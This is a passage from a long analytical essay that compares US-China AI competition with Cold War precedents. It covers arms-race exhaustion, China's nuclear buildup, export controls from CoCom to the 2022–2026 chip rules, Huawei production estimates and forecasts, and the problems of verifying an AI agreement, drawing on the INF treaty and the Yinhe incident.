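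The programme ran until 2016, and Chinese officials remember it as a success. As a precedent, it suggests that Beijing might respond to a spectacular American AI project by spending modestly across many fields. Much of China's current AI policy looks like that, though the country is now so much richer that modest spending can mean tens of billions of dollars.

### Exhaustion and the lure

In 2024 Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Mike Gallagher, who had chaired the House committee on China, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should try to win its contest with China instead of managing it. Reagan's pressure on Moscow was one of their models. They were writing about the whole rivalry, not AI in particular. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes Washington's AI strategy as combining maximum acceleration with maximum denial of technology,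 much as Western governments once restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Graylin is a critic of this strategy, and many officials who support it want to stay ahead but don't expect China to collapse.

Anyone who expects AI to exhaust China has to explain why China would spend that much. The Soviet Union suffered because it tried to match a richer rival. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says that the United States spends more than a trillion dollars a year on AI and China between 50 and 80 billion. The higher Chinese figure is less than half a percent of China's output. Such estimates depend on what is counted, but even a tenfold error would leave the burden far below the Soviet one. China also sells cars, batteries and solar panels worldwide, whereas the Soviet Union relied largely on oil.

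Another argument that China will fail is about its institutions. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* claims that no industrial revolution has ever emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism. Even if that is true, the Soviet Union copied several that began elsewhere.

The idea that an arms race can be a trap is familiar in China from a popular account of Star Wars, Reagan's missile defence programme, as a hoax designed to make Moscow waste its money. American investigators did find in 1994 that the Army had planned to fake a hit in early tests of a missile interceptor to mislead the Soviets. The interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work, and officials dropped the plan before the successful test of 1984. But the American government spent tens of billions of dollars on missile defence, and Reagan seems to have believed in it.

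Chinese authors now raise the same suspicion about Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump announced in 2025. Liu Qiang, of a Shanghai institute for strategic studies, commented in China Daily's *Beneath the Golden Dome* (2025) under the headline "Don't get drawn into a US-stirred arms race". He nevertheless considered the shield a natural result of new technology rather than a bluff, and said that $175 billion was not a huge sum by the standards of an arms race.

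Chinese writing on AI rarely goes that far. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks to officials, comes closest. In *China's AI Strategy*, he compares the American pursuit of superhuman AI to a Daoist's search for immortality, and predicts that the investment bubble around it will burst before 2030. He concludes that America may exhaust itself, but he doesn't claim that it wants China to do so, and he doesn't mention the Soviet Union. He still wants China to compete, and recommends subsidising cheap Chinese AI abroad, even at a loss, to win other countries' markets.

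*China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, another Chinese essay, translated by Sinification, says China should aim for rough parity in the most urgent areas without trying to crush its opponent. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks shared supply chains and dangers will limit the rivalry. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?*, Cai calls the result "symbiotic competition" but still wants China to develop its own technology.

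Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held unofficial talks on AI with Brookings since 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, call on China and the United States to develop and govern AI together. Their paper appeared in a collection published after the two presidents agreed in May to open official talks. Another CISS paper criticises talk of a race for making any cooperation look like a concession, and points to Cold War hotlines as a better precedent. Scholars who regularly talk to Americans are more likely than most to hold such views.

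The claim that some people in Beijing suspect a lure is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly about missile defence. Chinese authors who doubt the American approach to AI tend to call it wasteful or arrogant.

### What Chinese military authors write

Authors in the armed forces and the defence industry are much keener to compete. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the authors were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics. Ninety articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined.

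The earliest article, from 1988, describes an American computer system to help commanders make decisions and says that China should feel "some sense of urgency". Few others followed until 2015, after the Pentagon had announced a strategy to stay ahead of its rivals by using new technology, including AI. Chinese authors read the strategy as a plan to widen the American lead. The number of articles climbed quickly after AlphaGo's victories.

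Nearly all of these writers urge China to hurry. Wang Li, of a state electronics company, wrote in 2017 that being backward means being under the control of others, which is the lesson Chinese schoolbooks draw from the Opium Wars. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University argued that an army that fell behind in machines or computer networks could still catch up, but one that fell behind in AI might never do so, "because war may not give you time". Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who are among the few who disagree, warned in 2022 that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

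These authors worry about falling further behind the United States more than they hope to overtake it. People who publish on military AI usually believe in it, secret documents may differ, and the sample ends just as ChatGPT appeared and Washington restricted sales of advanced chips. Still, when Chinese military authors invoke the past, they seem to find the century of humiliation, which they treat as a reason to spend, more useful than the fall of the Soviet Union, which they treat as a reason for caution.

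### More warheads

China's nuclear forces are the best available test of whether Beijing acts on the lesson about arms races. For decades it seemed to: it kept a few hundred warheads while the superpowers had tens of thousands, and did not enlarge its arsenal much in response to SDI. It still officially says that it does not engage in a nuclear arms race with anyone.

China's nuclear build-up became visible around 2020. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that China had about 320 warheads in January 2020 and 600 in January 2025. The Pentagon estimated that China had a number in the low 200s in 2020 and in the low 600s by the end of 2024, and it expects more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 researchers studying satellite photographs found about 300 new missile silos in the deserts of northern China. China is still far from parity with the United States, which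 has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile, and Russia, which has about 4,300.

Chinese officials blame American missile defence for China's nuclear buildup, and their argument has some force. A country with few warheads can lose its deterrent if an enemy destroys most of them on the ground and a shield stops the rest. Du (2019) wrote in *“两弹一星”和工程科技的创新发展* that the American shield obliged China to keep its deterrent effective. Golden Dome has increased this fear. Van Oudenaren (2025) reports in *China’s Responses to the U.S. “Golden Dome” Missile Defense Initiative* that Chinese experts doubt that it will work or that Washington can pay for it. One state website said it would be dangerous whether it was a real threat or a "paper tiger". A government that feared being lured into an arms race would be more likely to ignore a system it thought would fail.

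But Golden Dome can't have caused a build-up that began years before Trump announced it, and the older American system has only 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles. Van Oudenaren also points out that Chinese critics of the shield don't acknowledge that China's own expansion has contributed to the security dilemma.

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, has the most developed explanation of why China's arsenal is growing. In his 2020 book on missile defence, he wrote that Americans see their system as aimed at North Korea, while Chinese experts expect it to grow until it threatens China. By 2024 he had come to think that politics explained more of the arsenal's growth than military need did. In his view, Chinese leaders believe that the United States is determined to stop their country's rise, and that a larger arsenal will make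 Washington accept China as an equal and treat it with more restraint. They may not have worked out in detail how they would use the extra weapons. Xi's concentration of power has also left fewer experts able to question the plan.

Zhao has to infer this from published texts and conversations, since the decisions are secret. Other analysts think China is preparing for a war over Taiwan and wants to be able to deter American nuclear threats. In both explanations, the build-up is a response to the fear of being bullied, and the Soviet example does little to slow it.

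China can also afford the warheads. SIPRI puts its military spending at about 1.7 percent of output, a small fraction of even the lowest independent estimates of the Soviet share. Chinese leaders may think the Soviet Union's mistake was spending beyond its means, and that China can build a great deal before it does the same. If they think about AI in the same way, Americans will not be able to infer much about how many data centres China intends to build from its warnings against an arms race.

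## Export controls: cutting off a rival, being cut off

For more than forty years, the United States and its allies also tried to hold the Soviet Union back by refusing to sell computers, machine tools and other goods with military uses to communist countries. Many Americans believe this is why Soviet computing fell so far behind. China faced the same restrictions, and for a time stricter ones. In the Chinese account, China responded to foreign refusals by learning to make the goods itself.

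### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in January 1950. It had no treaty and could not punish anyone. Its members, who eventually numbered seventeen, kept shared lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and any of them could veto another's request to sell a listed item. Governments also blocked sales on their own, as in 1977, when the Carter administration refused to let the American company Control Data sell the Soviet weather service a Cyber 76, one of the fastest computers of its day.

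Soviet computers were not always far behind American ones. The BESM-6, which a Moscow institute completed in 1967, could do about a million operations a second, and Soviet scientists used it for two decades. But at the end of the 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead of developing its own designs further. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

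Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) gives a similar account of the Soviet chip industry. Soviet engineers copied American chips, but American companies replaced their designs so quickly that even a perfect copy was out of date by the time a Soviet factory could make it. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), Benjamin Peters blames rivalry between ministries for the failure of plans for a Soviet computer network. CoCom caused none of these problems, though it probably made them worse.

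The Soviet Union also obtained a great deal of the technology that CoCom tried to withhold. In the early 1980s a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence about 4,000 secret documents showing how Soviet agents collected Western technology to order. In 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of a large American VAX computer that a dealer was sending to Moscow through South Africa. VAX engineers later etched a joke in Russian on one of their chips, addressed to anyone who copied it.

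In the best-known case, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, which could use them to make quieter submarine propellers. A Norwegian company supplied the machines' controls. After the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

East Germany offers better evidence for the controls. In 1988, after years of heavy spending and smuggling, its engineers presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with a one-megabit memory chip. Japanese firms were already mass-producing such chips, and East Germany never managed to. A spy can smuggle out a sample chip, but mass production takes a factory full of precise machines. However, East Germany had a planned economy and was also under an embargo, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the failure.

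### The embargo and the Soviet withdrawal

The United States banned all trade with China in December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War. In 1952 CoCom's members set up a separate committee for China, with a list of about 200 goods that they could sell to Moscow but not to Beijing. Many members saw little sense in this, since Moscow could buy the goods and pass them on. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 and most other members followed, but the American embargo lasted until 1971.

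The historian Shu Guang Zhang argues in *Economic Cold War* (2001) that the embargo made China depend more heavily on the Soviet Union, which strained their alliance. As the alliance broke up in 1960, Beijing faced what it saw as a second embargo, this time from an ally. On 16 July Moscow announced that it would recall all its specialists, and within about six weeks 1,390 had left, many taking their blueprints. According to Chinese histories, Moscow also cancelled 257 joint projects in science and technology.

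China's nuclear programme lost its Soviet help in June 1959, when Moscow refused to supply the sample atomic bomb it had promised. The Chinese named their own bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal. They tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. The Chinese call these achievements "two bombs, one satellite", and their leaders still cite them when asking engineers to do without foreign technology.

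China's bomb-makers received much foreign help before the break with Moscow, which the usual telling omits. According to John Lewis and Xue Litai's *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), Soviet engineers designed the Lanzhou plant that enriched the uranium for the 1964 test, and supplied much of its equipment. Of the 23 scientists the Chinese government honoured in 1999 for the bombs and the satellite, 21 had studied abroad. *China Builds the Bomb* estimates that the programme cost 10.7 billion yuan up to 1964, roughly what China spent on its whole defence in 1957 and 1958. Part of the work took place during a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

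### Satellites and a space station

The origin story of BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, begins with the Chinese freighter *Yinhe*, which the United States accused in 1993 of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors found none. In Chinese accounts, the American military also cut off the ship's GPS signal, leaving it adrift in the Indian Ocean. Washington has never confirmed this. Beijing approved BeiDou in 1994, launched the first satellites in 2000 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020.

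China also worked with foreign partners on satellite navigation. In 2003 it joined Galileo, the European system, as a paying partner. When the Europeans kept it out of the sensitive parts, it put more effort into a global system of its own. A Swiss company sold China atomic clocks, which navigation satellites need, before Chinese institutes could make good enough ones.

In 2011 Congress barred NASA from working with China without special permission, and it has renewed the rule every year since. China finished its own space station, Tiangong, in 2022, but the project began before the ban. In 1992 the Chinese leadership approved a plan that was to end in a station, and Russia sold China spacecraft technology in the 1990s. The ban removed an alternative that China might have preferred.

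### Engines and chips

Jet engines rarely feature in stories about Chinese self-reliance. China began work on the WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s but was still buying Russian engines for its best fighters thirty years later. The C919, China's first large modern airliner, entered service in 2023 with engines from a French-American joint venture. When Washington suspended sales of those engines for several weeks in 2025, China had no replacement ready.

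China's efforts to make its own chips have an even longer record of disappointment. A state project that began in 1990 took about seven years to get a factory in Wuxi working, and by then its technology was long out of date. A national fund set up in 2014 invested well over 100 billion yuan. The city of Wuhan backed a company called Hongxin, which promised a factory worth 128 billion yuan but had collapsed by early 2021 without producing any chips for sale.

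China's 1964 atomic bomb did not have to be better than an American one, and the army was its only customer. AI chips are much more like aircraft engines. Airlines and data centres can choose among suppliers and need thousands of identical parts that work every day, and the leading makers improve those parts every year. However, the Chinese state can force its own companies to accept worse chips, whereas it could not force foreign passengers to accept worse engines.

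### Two forecasts

The CoCom memory suggests controls on AI chips will produce a lasting gap. By that logic, if China cannot buy the best machines, it will copy what it can and remain several years behind competitors who keep advancing. Washington once aimed to stay only a couple of chip generations ahead of its rivals. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

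The Chinese memory leads to a forecast that China will suffer under export controls for some years, then make the restricted technology itself and never need the foreign supplier again. It also implies that a country should keep developing its own technology even if the supplier becomes willing to sell again.

The Soviet case is a poor guide to China in at least two ways. Soviet computer makers worked for ministries, whereas Chinese ones sell to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which compete with each other and will pay a lot for hardware that works. China can also retaliate more strongly than the Soviet Union ever could. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in electronics and weapons, and its restrictions on them in 2025 helped persuade Washington to seek a trade truce.

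### The rules since 2022

The United States at first cut off individual Chinese companies. In 2020, for example, it stopped the Taiwanese firm TSMC from making Huawei's chips. On 7 October 2022 it extended its restrictions to all of China, barring sales of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and of tools for making advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of these tools, later added their own restrictions.

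Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a version of its best chip that exchanged data with other chips just slowly enough to comply with the rules. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the model underlying R1, which caused the "Sputnik" alarm of January 2025. The Commerce Department banned the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia replaced it with the far weaker H20. In December 2024 the department also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

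The Trump administration has changed direction several times. It dropped Biden's plan to ration AI chips worldwide, stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip, and its regulators had summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features. On 8 December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations analysis, *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Since January 2026 American officials have reviewed applications one by one, and chips bound for China have had to pass through the United States, where they are subject to a 25 percent tariff.

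Chinese companies had always been free to rent American chips in other countries, but a rule that Washington filed on 16 November 2026 restricts this. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the rule brings rented computing into line with the limits on shipping chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, which is tiny by industry standards.

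The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chip restrictions among the disputes they left unresolved.

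### What the controls have done

The controls have clearly limited the number of chips that China can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, with 6 percent at the top of its range. In December 2025 McGuire forecast about 4 percent for 2026 and 2 percent for 2027, under assumptions that he considered generous to Huawei. Both are estimates, since Huawei does not publish its output.

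Chinese factories could probably make many more processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have enough advanced capacity to make tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if it made nothing else. But each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China is only beginning to make.

Huawei has filled part of the shortage with foreign parts. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of export controls. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will produce this year contain memory that was smuggled or that Huawei stockpiled before the 2024 restrictions. It expects the stockpile to run out this year, so Huawei's output in 2027 will be the first evidence of what it can produce without those reserves.

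Smugglers also bring finished chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived illegally in 2024, with 140,000 the most likely figure. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records of a chip diversion investigation in Singapore that involves Nvidia. Smuggled chips are expensive. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the company is not allowed to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan there in October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

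The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers customers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that his company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. Beijing had been funding a chip industry for decades, but Chinese internet companies preferred to buy from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts Huawei's expected AI chip sales for 2026 at $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Nvidia's data-centre business is still far larger, with revenue of $89 billion in a single quarter this summer.

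In October Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said its Ascend chips had probably overtaken Nvidia's in China, based on the figures Huawei could count. He also said Huawei was still far from meeting demand, and urged its suppliers to work faster. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), which reports the remarks, adds that prices quoted for one new Ascend chip had risen by 20 to 50 percent in two months. Huawei has brought the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). But the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, while Huawei's unit production will not quite double this year.

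The evidence that the controls held back Chinese AI, as intended, is much less clear. The gap between Chinese and American models did not obviously widen as the rules tightened. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to build competitive AI systems on its own hardware "is a fact", though Nvidia wants permission to sell there. DeepSeek, which would gain from playing down the problem, has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have caught up by now or might be no better off, and no data can settle which.

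### Why so few H200s reached China

The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but in July an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

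Sales then picked up briefly. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but gave no reason.

Believers in the lasting gap can easily explain this by saying that China needs the chips badly and Beijing is hurting its own companies out of pride or as a bargaining tactic. In 2025, when Beijing was turning away the H20, McGuire called the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get something better. Believers in independence can just as easily say that China has learned not to rely on a supplier that changes its rules every few months, so it is accepting a shortage now to build an industry. Huang, who wanted to sell the chips, similarly concluded that the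 controls had turned Chinese competitors into "giants".

Both explanations depend on why the number was small, and the evidence points to Beijing's import policy more than to a lack of demand. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, though several internet companies had each received about 10,000. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, at a list price of over $35 billion, which shows that they still wanted American chips.

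The Hong Kong figure is uncertain. It comes from two unnamed people, and at roughly $27,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion would cover only about 90,000 H200s. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the rest as sales, or the stockpile may be smaller than Reuters reported.

McGuire's bargaining theory has fit events poorly so far. Washington offered a chip six times as powerful, and Beijing still let in very few. Chinese officials seem to be rationing imports instead. They reportedly told companies to train models on American chips and run them on Chinese ones, and they may have been prepared to approve fewer than 200,000 American chips in total. That policy gives Huawei a protected market and keeps Chinese laboratories in the race. The Soviet Union, by contrast, took whatever Western computers it could get.

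This still doesn't show which forecast is right, because both predict scarcity and high prices in the early years. Only the lasting-gap forecast predicts that they will continue after that.

### Results that would count against each forecast

Both forecasts can also come true, because one is about how far China will lag and the other about whether it will need foreign chips. China could make all its own AI chips and still be years behind, just as it had its own nuclear weapons for decades but far fewer than the United States. Chan expects something like this. He told Brookings that he doubts Huawei's individual chips will ever match Nvidia's, but thinks they may be good enough to run models at large scale.

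BeiDou took 26 years to cover the world. If someone predicts that China will "eventually" become independent and allows the same 26 years from 2022, the prediction can't be judged wrong until 2048. The thresholds below are judgements, but most start from estimates published by Epoch AI and McGuire.

| By the end of | Would count against a lasting gap | Would count against delay, then independence |
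|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Huawei makes more than 10 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia | Huawei's output falls once its foreign memory runs out |
| 2028 | Huawei passes 10 percent using only Chinese memory | Using only Chinese memory, Huawei is still at about 1 percent |
| 2030 | A Chinese chip, made in volume, is less than two years behind Nvidia's best | Chinese laboratories still need foreign chips to train their best models |

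The 2028 threshold is the hardest to reach. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay near 1 percent until then if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much usable memory as China made for Huawei that year, Huawei would reach only about 11 percent. If it passed 10 percent with no foreign memory, Epoch AI would have badly misjudged Chinese factories. The 2030 result depends partly on whether China can build its own extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and which only the Dutch company ASML now makes. Epoch AI doubts that China will do so before 2030.

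Models need a separate test from chips, because Washington cares about chips mainly for what people can do with them. If the best Chinese models are still less than a year behind at the end of 2028, while Chinese chips are as far behind as McGuire expects, the controls will have held back Chinese chips but largely failed in their purpose. If the gap between models has grown beyond eighteen months, the controls will look much more successful. The restrictions on rented computing should begin to affect models that Chinese companies train from the spring of 2027, so 2026 models are little evidence of whether those restrictions work.

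All these tests assume that the rules stay roughly as they are, but the rules may change. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the public can comment on the November rule until 19 January. If Washington lets Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China next year, and Beijing lets them in, there will no longer be a fair test of the lasting-gap forecast.

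## Verification: who inspects whom

Washington does not need Beijing's consent to refuse to sell it chips, but an agreement to limit AI would require each government to see enough of the other's data centres to know that it was keeping its word. Americans remember a rival that cheated until inspectors got in, while the Chinese remember foreigners who searched them on false grounds.

### Soviet cheating and the INF treaty

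In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. It then set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that went on developing them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed bad meat until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors. One of them, Ken Alibek, later wrote that he had been sure the Americans were cheating too, and changed his mind only after touring their former weapons sites in December 1991.

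The United States also made an accusation on poor evidence. From 1981 the Reagan administration charged that Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia were using toxins known as "yellow rain". Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, argued that the story had collapsed, and Meselson thought the yellow spots were bee droppings. In the same years, Washington was underestimating a real programme.

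The Krasnoyarsk radar was a clearer case. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction in the middle of Siberia. Soviet officials said for years that it was for tracking objects in space. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that it was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He had already told the Americans that it was an early-warning radar and that the Soviets had chosen the site for convenience and to save money (Arms Control Wonk, 2019).

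Some American conservatives draw a pessimistic lesson from such cases. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the US government is so reluctant to endanger negotiations by acting on a rival's violations that it keeps to agreements long after the other side has stopped. Krasnoyarsk only partly fits this argument. The US government complained about the radar there for six years, prominent supporters of arms control also objected, and Mikhail Gorbachev had it pulled down because he wanted a new treaty.

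The happier memory is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Reagan often summed up his approach with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify".

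Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it left the treaty. Many Americans conclude that a closed government will cheat when nobody is looking and that inspectors can stop it. This view suggests that China would break any AI agreement it could break in secret, and that if it refused inspection it would have something to hide.

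### The *Yinhe*

Foreigners ran China's customs service from the 1850s until the Communists took power. Its head, nearly always a Briton, was called the Inspector General, and after 1901 much of the revenue he collected went to the Boxer indemnity. Communist leaders were sensitive about foreign control, even by an ally. In 1958 Mao Zedong angrily rejected Soviet proposals for a jointly owned radio station and a joint submarine fleet.

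The case Chinese officials cite most often is the *Yinhe*, the freighter in the BeiDou story. It left the Chinese port of Dalian for the Persian Gulf on 15 July 1993. American intelligence agencies believed it was taking Iran thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, which can be used to make mustard gas and nerve gas. In an oral history edited by van Heijst (2018), John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalled that his colleagues thought the intelligence was "solid gold", though some wondered whether China was setting them up. They waited until the ship had left Chinese ports before raising the matter, partly because they feared someone would remove the evidence. Tkacik said customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's manifest but could not open it because the cargo was packed too tightly.

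Beijing made the dispute public in early August. A Chinese assistant foreign minister called the charge groundless and suggested that the two countries inspect the cargo together at its first port of unloading, according to the Roanoke Times' *Chinese Ship Stopped by U.S* (1993). The Independent's *US cargo threat* reported that Secretary of State Warren Christopher vowed to inspect the ship and said the United States had "reliable information".

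American warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, and several Gulf states refused to let it dock. It waited at sea for more than three weeks. The United States had no legal right to board it there (Los Angeles Times, *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran*, 1993), so diplomats had to negotiate a search. Washington first wanted its own warships to conduct the search. Beijing refused but agreed to let Saudi Arabia do it (Roanoke Times, *China Rebukes U.S. Error*, 1993).

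The search began at the Saudi port of Dammam on 28 August, with Chinese and American officials present. By Tkacik's count, about 23 of the Americans were from the CIA. They went straight to the suspect container and found toys and ballpoint pens. They then had the rest of the ship's 628 containers checked and found none of the chemicals they were looking for. On 4 September, representatives of all three governments signed a statement saying so.

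The State Department conceded the same day that the search had "revealed no evidence of these chemicals". Its spokesman, Mike McCurry, called the inconvenience to the ship and to the Chinese and Saudi governments "unfortunate", but said Washington had to act when it had credible evidence. He thanked China for its cooperation but did not apologise. The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* also quoted officials who privately still believed that the chemicals had been on board and that the crew had unloaded or dumped them. One said, "I don't give a good goddamn whether it was on the ship or not", because what mattered to him was that other countries saw America act.

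China demanded a public apology and 13 million dollars, and received neither. The party newspaper *People's Daily* accused Washington of pressuring other countries with unfounded intelligence. Chinese officials also wanted to cast doubt on the American charge that China had sold missile parts to Pakistan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. The United States had imposed sanctions over those sales a few weeks earlier, also on the basis of intelligence.

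Nobody has published proof of what happened. In 1997 a State Department official told a Senate hearing that someone had intended to load the chemicals, and that "the Chinese lucked out." James Lilley, a former ambassador to Beijing, thought the Americans "fell right into their trap", according to the Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran*. Di Hua, a Chinese arms-control scholar then at Stanford University, said the chemicals were on the first manifest but Chinese customs stopped them. His account explains the paperwork and the ballpoint pens without assuming that China set a trap or that the crew dumped the chemicals at night.

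American suspicions of Chinese chemical exports had some basis. In May 1997 Washington imposed sanctions on several Chinese companies and individuals over chemical sales to Iran. Two of the companies called the charges "absolutely drawn from the air", according to the Arms Control Association (1997).

The *Yinhe* story has changed in the retelling. It is now sometimes linked to the phrase "unforgettable humiliation", but the South China Morning Post's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* attributes those words to a retired colonel describing the 1996 missile tests near Taiwan. The usual Chinese version also plays down that Beijing proposed a joint inspection and that an inspection cleared China. People remember that a stronger country made a false accusation and faced no consequences. Someone reasoning from this memory would expect American claims of Chinese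 cheating on AI to be mistaken or invented, and would want somebody other than Washington to decide when inspections take place.

### Why openness can be dangerous

Reagan's proverb, "trust, but verify," treats verification as a cure for distrust. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why verification often isn't available. Inspectors who see enough to be sure a state isn't cheating may also learn where its bases are weak, how few weapons it has or how its leaders are guarded.

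They set this out in a model with two states. One of them could secretly arm, and the other might agree to concessions if it doesn't. The first state will keep the bargain if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is what the state would gain if it managed to arm, λ is the chance that it manages in any one period, and k is the cost of trying. On the left, S is the value the agreement creates by saving both countries the cost of an arms race or a war. A state that cheats loses its share of S if monitors catch it in the attempt, which happens with probability τ, or if it succeeds and everyone can see the new weapons. The factor δ discounts future gains and losses relative to present ones.

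Monitoring has to be better if a state could arm quickly or would gain a great deal from arming. This sets a minimum value for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state has learned so much that it would do better to attack or arm than to keep its promise. An agreement that depends on inspection is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

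The model implies that if openness revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, despite their distrust and however strong the temptation to cheat.

The INF talks show how negotiators can create room for agreement between the two limits. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept the proposal either, because it would let Soviet inspectors walk around American weapons plants. In the second round, negotiators agreed on continuous access to one factory in each country, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. By then Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

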